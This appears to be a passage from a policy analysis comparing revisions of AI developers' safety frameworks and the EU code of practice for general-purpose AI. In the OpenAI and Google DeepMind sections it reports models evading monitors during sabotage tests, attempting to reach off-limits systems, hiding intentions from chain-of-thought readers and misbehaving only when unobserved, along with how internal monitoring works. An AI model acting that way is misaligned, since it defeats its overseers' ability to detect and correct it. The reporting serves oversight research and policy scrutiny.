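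A risk has to meet five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new (nobody could bring it about with the tools of 2021), and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't explain which of these persuasion fails. It had already measured persuasion when it rated o3-mini, and its own description of the Critical level sounds severe. The best argument for excluding persuasion is probably the last criterion, because propaganda tends to work slowly and other people can answer it. That describes today's influence campaigns fairly well, but it applies much less to a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

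Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that society could not cope with persuasion at the Critical level even with advance warning. The essay argued that OpenAI should not hand off the High level either, but conceded that others could do some of the work on Medium risks. It also reported an assessment by OpenAI's own o3 model, which called the company's argument coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. AI Lab Watch sided with OpenAI on this point. It was somewhat worried about models that deceive or manipulate, but less worried about their ability to change people's views.

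In the same revision, OpenAI created Research Categories for abilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it moved nuclear and radiological threats there. Persuasion seems to belong there too, which makes its exclusion hard for OpenAI to explain. If society has to help with a risk, the developer should share the work, and perhaps keep measuring the ability so that society has some warning. OpenAI's stated reason therefore supports a smaller change than the one it made.

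### What OpenAI added

The five criteria are themselves an improvement, because outsiders can now argue about whether a given risk meets them. OpenAI also listed example safeguards for models that reach High, where the beta had spoken mostly of scores. And it fixed the baseline for biology at the tools of 2021. As AI models spread, a developer could otherwise argue that its newest one adds little to what people can already get from the last. (Another clause does let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.)

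The largest addition concerns misalignment. The beta had one sentence on the subject, which applied only at Critical. Under version 2, a model that reaches High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The company can meet this requirement by supporting one or more of five claims:

- the model can't carry out harmful tasks on its own;
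- it applies human values consistently;
- it follows instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm;
- monitoring by people and AI detects and stops harmful actions;
- its permissions and surroundings prevent it from doing harm.

AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to internal use but doubted several of the proposed ways to prove these claims. OpenAI suggests red-teaming and a clean record from earlier models as evidence that a model has good values. A model that takes harmful actions only rarely, or only when it doesn't detect a test, could pass both. The post also objected that the High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether the model has to enable nearly all novices or one in ten thousand.

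### An argument that version 2 guarantees nothing

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for its users. They assessed how strongly each provision pushes the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee toward an action. People can work around provisions that "request", "encourage" or "discourage" an action, but not those that "demand" or "refuse" it. The weakest provisions merely "allow" it. The researchers also compared the risks OpenAI tracks with 24 kinds of AI risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

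They found that the framework requests some evaluation for three of the 24 kinds and requires it for none. The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, sets the budget for its work and can reject its advice or act without it. They also argued that OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities by deleting that level.

The main result follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially just a PDF, and no PDF can force a chief executive to do anything. By that standard, no voluntary policy guarantees anything, and that includes the beta version of the framework. The count of 24 is also a little unfair because it includes issues such as unequal performance across groups, which a document about harms that could kill thousands was never meant to cover.

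Their tables are more useful for showing exactly who can get out of each obligation and how. Most of these ways out already existed in 2023. The analysis is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's arrangement is weak, but it doesn't show that the revision made it weaker. The same goes for the point about Medium models, which OpenAI could release under either version.

### A second document, for regulators

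OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for regulators in May 2026, covers smaller disasters than the company's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The company sorts most of the risks into three tiers. For cybersecurity and biology, the top tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. The tiers for loss of control are mostly new. They describe, for instance, a model that can reliably evade a range of tests and hide its intentions from anyone reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

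Persuasion is also on a list of risks again, probably because of the EU code. It is now called harmful manipulation and includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI assigned it no tiers, so no level of persuasive ability requires the company to do anything in particular. OpenAI called its approach "exploratory" and repeated that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

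The two documents have quite different rules for their own revision.

| | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles a change | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive or a delegate decides | The legal department oversees the process |
| Role of the board | Its safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | The same committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary see material changes |
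| Publication | No stated duty to publish changes or reasons | Changelog with justifications within 30 days, for material changes |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, with a plan to fix any breach of the EU code |

The governance document is the one with legal force, because California requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish. It is also harder to change quietly, since OpenAI must disclose material changes within 30 days of making them. However, the public may still learn of a change after it has taken effect, and OpenAI judges which changes are material.

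The *Preparedness Framework* is easier to change than the governance document, but only the *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to halting development at Critical. The governance document lets OpenAI approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. It also applies mainly to released models, and only in some cases to models in internal use. OpenAI could therefore delete the commitment to halt from the voluntary framework without changing the legal document. The governance document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides, and lawyers would have to determine whether that reference makes any of the voluntary text enforceable.

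### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. This forecast, which was not a promise, proved wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
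| August 18 | Described new monitoring and isolation rules, and said it would revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

It is unclear whether this satisfied the rule to halt development at Critical until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The company never stopped all work on Astra. In its defense, until September 1 it had only been unable to rule out Critical, and by then it had written stricter controls. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI also began to act before it was certain. The governance document describes this practice of treating a threshold as crossed when in doubt, which Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February.

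Version 2 lists example safeguards only for the High level. It does not require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard in advance or to get anyone else to agree to it. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard in the same weeks that it judged whether Astra met it. AI Lab Watch noted this gap when version 2 came out.

The results show how much depends on that judgment. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported the worrying result that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to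 carry out sabotage. Filters and monitoring add protection beyond the model's own refusals, but the framework doesn't help a reader decide whether refusing 91.5% of requests is enough.

OpenAI's new practice goes well beyond the text of its framework. For models at least as capable as Sol, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) during training runs and tests that involve tools. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

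Version 2 mentions monitoring and isolation, but only as examples, not as a checklist. It also ties safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment, which arguably leaves out a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. The August measures fill that gap. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Even so, they followed a documented failure and required OpenAI to spend time and money, which makes them one of the better examples of learning by any developer.

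OpenAI had not added what it learned to the *Preparedness Framework* by December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring from research through release, but it is another post on the company's website, not part of the framework. OpenAI could relax the 30-minute rule without issuing a new version of the framework. The governance document may constrain OpenAI better, because the company promised to keep it current with its policies and procedures.

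## What do the revisions of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers show?

Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework in less than two years, so its changes came more gradually than OpenAI's. It lists all four on one web page, which makes them easy to compare. Meta and xAI have each made one notable revision. By the end of 2025, most other developers had published one version or none.

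### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In 2026 it added two lower ones, called Tracked Capability Levels. If these count too, every version has had seven levels, although their content has changed a good deal.

| Risk | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, Feb 2025 | 3.0, Sep 2025 | 3.1, Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and similar weapons | Helping amateurs with known threats; helping experts with new ones | Helping actors with few resources cause mass casualties | Helping actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm | The same, plus a lower level for significant harm |
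| Cyberattacks | Automating attacks on weak targets; helping amateurs make severe attacks | Automating attacks on weak targets; making major attacks about ten times cheaper | Helping with major attacks enough to add severe harm | Unchanged |
| AI research | Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress; full automation | Doubling the pace of AI progress; full automation | Substantial acceleration; automating any Google team that improves AI | Unchanged |
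| Autonomy | Renting hardware and running copies of itself | Removed | None | None |
| Misalignment | None | Two exploratory levels | Two levels, "illustrative only" | One lower level |
| Manipulation | None | None | One exploratory level | Unchanged |

Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerated AI research gradually became less specific. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 gave the example of a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 (2025) instead gave the example of overall AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. The two figures may describe nearly the same speed, since in Anthropic's worked example algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Version 3.0 (2025) deleted both the figure and the period, and refers only to "historical rates".

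The wording also changed from the 2024 version, in which a model reached this level if it "could" accelerate research. Version 2.0 used "can or has been used", and versions since 3.0 have used only "has been used". A model therefore reaches the level only after it has sped up progress. This change is a loosening, although Google DeepMind also sets earlier alert thresholds, which may give it some warning.

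The threshold for full automation moved the other way. At first, a model had to do the work at a fraction of the cost of human labor. Now the cost only has to be roughly comparable, so a model could reach the threshold sooner.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the most critical threats. That may describe the new emphasis on severe harm, but it is a strange way to describe a revision that removed the figures for both cyberattacks and AI research.

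### From "would" to "may"

Google DeepMind weakened its language about stopping in each of its first two revisions. In 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning point before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or else add protocols such as more precise tests. In 2025, it wrote that its response "may involve putting" deployment or development on hold. In version 3.0, it dropped the sentence and listed conditions under which it would accept a model's risk. METR still counted Google DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting development, presumably because a model that fails the conditions for accepting risk should not go ahead.

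The company is firmer about deployment. Since version 2.0, it has required a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, for any model that reaches a critical level for misuse. An internal body must approve the safety case before general release. The company said every critical capability deserved this process. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to all external deployments, and to large-scale internal use of models that reach a research threshold.

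Google DeepMind's framework mostly recommends security levels rather than requiring them. The first version described four levels of protection above the status quo but did not assign them to particular dangers. Version 2.0 recommended the second of RAND's five levels for weapons and cyberattacks, the third for accelerated AI research and the fourth for fully automated AI research. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presented these recommendations as the minimum that the whole field should apply. The company can still accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for instance because other developers apply the same level to similar models.

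In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind raised the recommended security level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. The suggested measures include background checks, a dedicated team for insider risks and a 24-hour response service. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction eleven months earlier, when it narrowed its protection against insiders. However, Google DeepMind says its security often exceeds its recommendations, so the change may have required little new work.

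Version 3.1 also loosens the rule for reassessing updated models, in a way that is easy to miss. Previously, Google DeepMind would reassess a model if an update gave it meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, explaining that such a change might undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The new text turns that explanation into an extra condition, so a full assessment is required only if Google DeepMind believes the improvement could undermine those reasons. The company may run lighter tests to help it decide, but it can now skip the full assessment if it expects the result to be reassuring.

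Other small changes tightened the framework in one place and loosened it in another. Version 3.1 drops the words "for example" that introduced the conditions for accepting risk in version 3.0, which makes the list firmer. But the company now promises to have the framework "reviewed" at least once a year, rather than "updated". That promise is harder to check, because outsiders can see whether the framework was updated but not whether it was reviewed privately.

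### Misalignment and manipulation at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind removed its autonomy threshold in February 2025. It explained in a footnote that a new section covered most of the danger by addressing deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. The company also thought that the misuse of autonomous models required no special deployment safeguards.

Google DeepMind soon weakened the deceptive alignment section that had justified removing the autonomy threshold. Version 2.0 called automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning "an effective mitigation" at the first deceptive alignment level, and said developers should prepare safety cases and test them. Seven months later, version 3.0 labeled the section "illustrative only", attached no conditions for accepting the risk, and said only that the company might apply the monitoring. Flynn and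 colleagues nevertheless described version 3.0 as an expansion of the framework's approach to misalignment. That description was fair for the research thresholds, where the company now required safety cases for large-scale internal use, but the deceptive alignment section no longer required anything.

Version 3.1 repaired part of this. A model that might be able to evade basic oversight now triggers periodic assessments, which cover risky internal uses as well as public ones. If Google DeepMind finds the internal risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards. The company also deleted the second misalignment level, for models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor effectively. In the changelog, it reports merging misalignment with AI research but does not mention the deletion. Little is lost in practice, because that level had no safeguards attached, only a note that research was under way,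 but it had marked the point at which the company's main safeguard would fail.

Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind also thought that such harm spreads relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so it judged very costly security unnecessary but kept the threshold. This seems the more sensible use of the argument, because slow harm can still be severe and the company will at least keep measuring this ability.

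The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the latest revision an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and the higher security standard. It found the new governance section thin. The section is one paragraph long and, like version 3.0, names no responsible body.

### Meta's move from "stop" to "develop"

Meta's changelog dates the second version of its framework April 7, 2026. In that version, the company renamed the framework and changed the instructions for its two highest risk levels.

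| Provision | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Access to a Critical model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Harm that counts as new | Impossible with existing tools | Impossible with existing tools, leaving out general-purpose AI |
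| Person who approves deployment | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta's revision changed the risk labels more than it changed what the company may do. Under the old text (Meta, 2025), Meta could already release a model rated High once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and could resume work on one rated Critical once it had identified adequate safeguards. The new text is stricter in requiring safeguards that Meta has "defined, implemented and validated" before it continues developing a Critical model. But it drops the promise to pause while Meta investigates, and its limit on who can use the model is much vaguer. The new framework also leaves unclear which standard applies to continued development. The main text requires a reduction in risk to moderate or lower, whereas the summary table allows development to continue if catastrophic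 risks are "within acceptable levels".

Meta also says it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main test for High and Critical risk. This change tightens the framework less than it appears to. A model can contribute to an attack without being essential to it, but the old High level already covered models that gave significant help toward one. The new wording mainly adds models that could contribute to a catastrophe while Meta is still developing them.

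The new baseline for harm, which Meta's changelog does not mention, is a clearer improvement. Under the old text, Meta could have argued that a danger was no longer new because rival models already made it possible, but it can't easily argue that now.

Meta's move toward closed models probably explains some of the revision. In 2025 it said it intended to "continue to openly release models". The new framework treats publishing weights as one of five kinds of deployment, alongside internal use, limited access, trials on a small share of users, and closed release. Muse Spark, the first model Meta assessed under the new framework, powers Meta's own assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that developers could use the model's newest version through an online interface.

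A company can add filters and monitoring to a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can remove its safeguards. "Deploy with mitigations" is therefore a more reasonable rule for closed models than for open ones. Meta partly accounts for this difference, since it will test models intended for open release against attackers who can retrain them. However, it did not cite its change in business strategy as a reason for the new labels.

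Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the revised framework "more rigorous" but did not mention "Stop" or "Do not release", both of which are quoted in the changelog at the back of the framework. Readers of the announcement alone would have learned about the additions but not the softer instructions. Meta also promises to justify updates in the changelog, but its first substantial entry lists changes without giving reasons.

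### Meta's numerical limits

In 2025, Meta said that the science of evaluation could not yet supply definitive numbers for how much a model helps an attacker. The new framework contains several numbers, most of them as examples:

- *Cyberattacks.* A model stays at moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each.
- *Biological weapons.* Before release, a model that exceeds moderate risk must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of attack.
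- *Misaligned behavior.* A model with certain abilities must score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misbehavior by AI agents.

Numbers make a framework easier to check, but these are not very demanding. A model could meet the biological limit while giving unsafe answers to 60% of requests under attack. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of failing, an attacker who tried five times would have only about a 1% chance of failing all five. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may consistently refuse the same question, but persistence would surely help. Meta says it may raise the limit for more capable models, and it lists other requirements, including consistent refusal against the best known attacks.

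Meta's test for faster AI research is more promising. Meta suggests that progress has accelerated substantially if a model saturates benchmarks in several fields within six months of their publication, and this happens with at least two recent benchmarks in each field over 18 months. A new benchmark may be too easy, which would trigger the test falsely. But outsiders can observe when a benchmark was published and when it was saturated, whereas Anthropic's doubling test depends on a counterfactual rate and largely private data.

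Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated April 28, concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels" for release in the company's assistant. Reports like this are the revision's most useful addition, because Meta has to explain its reasoning for each model, describe known weaknesses in its tests and, where it safely can, give reasons for redactions.

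### xAI's optional thresholds

xAI's framework shows why a numerical limit can still be a weak commitment. xAI emphasizes quantitative benchmarks more than most developers do, according to METR. But in August 2025 it made the change from "would" to "may" that Stelling and colleagues criticized.

METR quotes xAI's revised framework as describing thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage safety. Under that wording, an outsider could show that a model had exceeded a limit without showing that xAI had broken a promise. METR also found no commitment in the framework to draw out a model's full ability during tests, and no schedule for testing. Both omissions matter more for a developer that relies on test scores, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Meta's limits have more support because it promises to give models good tools and ample computing power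 during tests, and keeps some of the tests away from the teams that train the models.

### Developers with one version or none

METR's December 2025 index gives update dates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Meta has since updated its framework too. The index lists a single version each for Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Naver. None of the twelve companies with frameworks was Chinese, although three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

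A framework that never changes may be stable or neglected, and you can't tell which from the text alone. Microsoft, for example, may have held its six-monthly discussions and decided to change nothing, or it may not have held them. A short public note after each discussion would show that it took place.

Amazon applies safeguards when its tests "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. This places the burden of proof on showing that a model is dangerous, which Anthropic's policy has done only since 2026. Amazon's wording was in its first version, so comparing versions would not show it as a loosening, but comparing companies can reveal weak provisions like this one.

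### How well companies record their changes

The table compares the four companies with the most extensive records. Anthropic appears to be the only one that publishes redlines.

| Company | Record of changes | Where it gives reasons | A change missing from the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changelog for every revision, redlines for five of eight | Mostly in the changelog | Risk Reports may leave out some unreleased models |
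| OpenAI | Changelog of twelve items | Changelog and announcement | End of the promise of independent audits |
| Google DeepMind | Changelog of six items, for version 3.1 only | Announcements, and footnotes in version 2.0 | Extra condition for reassessing updated models |
| Meta | Changelog | A general announcement | End of the stated intention to keep releasing models openly |

Google DeepMind explained its removal of the autonomy threshold in 2025, before it had a changelog. Meta has a candid changelog, but it gives no reasons for the changes. A good revision record would list every change in what the framework permits alongside the evidence for it, and none of the four companies does this consistently.

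### Which provisions spread

By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all moved toward judging, in a written argument or report, whether a model is safe enough with its safeguards in place. All four also address misalignment and some of the risks from internal use. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta measure at least some dangers against a world without current AI tools.

Developers have also converged on weaker language about stopping. Within seven months, Google DeepMind dropped its sentence about putting work on hold, Anthropic ended its promise to pause, and Meta removed the instruction to stop. OpenAI's framework still contains its promise to halt at the Critical level.

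Other provisions remain unusual. Of the four, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. It also added lower warning levels a year after OpenAI removed its own. Only Meta publishes numerical limits for refusals and honesty, and only Meta proposes a public test for faster AI research.

METR's list of nine common elements gives a rough measure of what later adopters copied. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published first, had all nine, as did Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon had eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. Every later adopter included the clause on revision, but five left out the commitment to draw out a model's full ability in tests, and four left out conditions for halting development. The companies were thus more likely to omit provisions that could prove expensive. The count measures only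 whether an element is present, so a framework with vague promises may score too high.

Early adopters sometimes appear to have copied later ones. In February 2025, Meta set out four criteria for the risks it would cover. Two months later, OpenAI adopted nearly the same criteria and added that a risk must be measurable. Both companies may have drawn on a common source.

Meta used Google DeepMind's exact phrase for faster AI research, progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind had already removed a number from its wording when Meta adopted the phrase, and Meta added its own measurable test in a footnote.

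## What changed between the drafts of the EU's code of practice, and in the law behind it?

The European Union wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI largely in public, over three drafts and a final text. In the second draft, the drafters explained many of their changes and often said who had asked for them. Companies rarely do this when they revise their own frameworks.

The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has met its duties under the AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The drafters assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

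### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, chose them partly because they had no financial stake in the matter. They chaired four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session in September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

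Anyone in this larger group could comment in writing. AI companies also had their own workshops with the chairs from October 2024. For the third round, the chairs also planned workshops for civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

| Text | Published | Written comments closed |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | November 28, 2024 |
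| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | January 15, 2025 |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | March 30, 2025 |
| Final text | July 10, 2025 | None |

The drafters had three weeks to revise the first draft in response to 354 submissions. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that some provisions might be unchanged only because the drafters had not yet reached them. They took longer over the later texts, and the final one came about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of May 2.

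The next table covers four provisions. Its last column gives the net change from the second draft to the final text, including any changes made in the third draft.

| Provision | First draft to second | Second draft to final text |
|---|---|---|
| List of systemic risks | Neither | No clear ranking |
| External evaluation | Probably looser | Mostly tighter |
| Keeping and updating a framework | Mostly clarification | No clear ranking, but looser on publication |
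| Reporting serious incidents | Mostly clarification | Mostly tighter |

### The list of systemic risks

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, automated AI research became part of a broader risk called loss of human oversight. The drafters said they had clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves, which probably explains the merger. Companies still had to consider the danger, so the change neither tightened nor loosened the code.

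The third draft took discrimination off the list, possibly because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to highly advanced capabilities. The second draft had attributed discrimination to a model's tendencies, and a less capable model can discriminate as easily as a more capable one.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the remaining four risks and mentioned non-discrimination among the examples companies must draw on when they look for others. A company has to define measurable tiers for each of these four risks, but it can use different criteria for any other risk if tiers aren't suitable. On a plain reading, the requirement for tiers makes it hard to justify OpenAI's decision to set none for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

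The final text also defines some of the listed risks more broadly. The entry on weapons now includes accidents, and the one on manipulation covers attempts to influence a few high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. A company therefore has to do more about these risks, and less about discrimination, than under the second draft.

### External evaluation

The first draft already proposed outside testing, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported. But respondents of all kinds asked what would make an outside assessor adequate. Some wanted stricter requirements, while others thought outside assessment should be entirely voluntary.

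The drafters compromised in the second draft. A company would need outside assessors before release only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. This probably loosened the requirement, although the first draft was vague enough that some companies might have read it the same way.

The final text reverses the default. A company must have independent evaluators test its model unless one of two exceptions applies:

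- *Similar safety.* The model is about as safe as a "safe reference model", and the company has detailed knowledge of that model's design and safeguards.
- *No evaluator.* The company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

The first exception is narrower than its counterpart in the second draft, which would have let a company point to any comparable model on the EU market. But a company will rarely know enough about a rival's closed model to use it as a reference. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports earlier discussion of removing the requirement altogether.

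The revision still loosened two requirements for outside assessment. Outsiders now have to carry out only model evaluations, whereas the second draft had them conduct the relevant parts of the whole risk assessment. A company with little expertise of its own also no longer needs outside help if its model resembles a safe reference model.

### Keeping a framework up to date

Under the second draft, a company would assess at least every six months whether its framework was adequate. The final text loosens this to every 12 months. But a company must now assess the framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own compliance with it, is failing. A serious incident or a near miss can provide such grounds. The second draft only encouraged these extra reviews.

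The new arrangement responds better to events, but it relies on the company to notice them. It also halves the number of scheduled reviews, which can catch problems that nobody has noticed.

The second draft also proposed performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The third draft removed them to give companies more freedom in how they met the Code's aims, according to LexisNexis (2025). Some were of little use, because a company could score 100% by documenting a procedure for every commitment, even if the procedures were poor. But one indicator would have compared a framework's rigor with that of similar companies' frameworks, and the second draft also asked for risk tiers on a common scale where possible. Both would have made frameworks easier to compare, but neither was kept.

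For outsiders, the most important loosening is in what companies must publish. Under the second draft, companies would have published their frameworks, with redactions. Under the final text, they publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office receives the full text and each update, with a changelog that gives reasons. Outsiders who have only summaries can't reliably track changes in the wording, although California's SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

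### Reporting serious incidents

The second draft would have required companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the words of the Act. The final text sets deadlines that run from when a company learns its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
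| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Companies must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. They must keep their records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft. Samwald and colleagues explained that information about the causes of an incident is often scattered, and may be lost by the time a company learns of the incident.

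Near misses are more common than disasters, so they are a good source of evidence for improving rules. The first draft was inconsistent about them, and the second only encouraged companies to report them. The final text still does not require separate reports on near misses, but companies must include relevant data on them when reporting a serious incident.

The second draft would have required a company to describe in its framework what corrective measures it might take after an incident, and when. This useful duty would have worked much like an if-then commitment, but the final text has no equivalent.

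### Whose requests appeared in the next draft

The drafters' explanations in the second draft are the best public evidence of who influenced the Code. The table lists some of the requests and concerns they described.

| Who raised it | Request or concern | Response in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | No strict mandate for outside assessment | Partly accepted: assessment required in two cases |
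| Other stakeholders | Mandatory outside testing before release | Partly accepted: the same two cases |
| AI companies | Publishing reports on models is too burdensome | Partly accepted: more redactions allowed |
| AI companies | Submitting a report might imply a need for approval | Accepted: the report is due at release, not before |
| Some respondents | Estimating computing power before training is an extra burden | Mostly rejected: the duty stayed, with some clarification |
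| Various stakeholders | Restate the main legal protections for whistleblowers | Accepted |

The drafters replied that a company was unlikely to begin such an expensive training run without a reasonable estimate of the computing power involved. They eased several duties after companies complained, but they did not always yield to industry.

None of these explanations attributes any change to a government, although the drafters met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. Governments may have asked for few changes, or made their requests in meetings with no public record.

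The later texts favor companies on some points but not others. Companies won a partial concession on external evaluation in December 2024 but had lost most of it by July 2025. The final text further eased their publication duties.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the social effects of AI, said the third draft drew largely on what companies already did. It saw value in a shared standard but thought the Code would, for now, work better as a compliance tool than as a way to raise standards.

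### Why a match does not prove influence

When a requested change appears in the next draft, the request may have led to it, but the drafters might have made it anyway. Suppose they would have made 60% of the requested changes without being asked, and the requests raised this to 80%. Then they would have made three-quarters of the changes that matched a request anyway. Nobody knows the real percentages or can work them out by counting matches.

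Several groups may also have asked for the same thing, or the drafters and the companies may have relied on the same source. The institute's comment is relevant because the Code would match many company preferences, even if no company had lobbied for them, if the drafters started from existing company practice.

The drafters' explanations are stronger evidence than a match, because the drafters knew why they had made a change and had little reason to exaggerate their concessions to industry. For example, they wrote that they had revised the publication commitment after companies called it overly burdensome. But the companies had also argued that it went beyond what the Act requires. A code meant to help companies comply with the Act can't easily require much more than the Act does, so the drafters might have revised the commitment on legal advice alone.

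Better evidence would include drafts written before the comments arrived, records of the company workshops, and the full set of submissions. A researcher could then check how often the drafters made changes that nobody had requested and how they decided when two groups asked for opposite things.

Even a clear record of influence would provide little evidence about regulatory learning, because nobody had yet used the Code. The drafters were responding to arguments and forecasts about how it would work. Some of these may have drawn on companies' experience with their own frameworks, but the drafts do not separate such evidence from complaints about cost.

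### The AI Act's deadlines

The EU also formally amended the AI Act in July 2026, for the first time since adopting it in June 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission had proposed the amendments in November 2025 to simplify the rules. They took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the duties they postponed would have applied.

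| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
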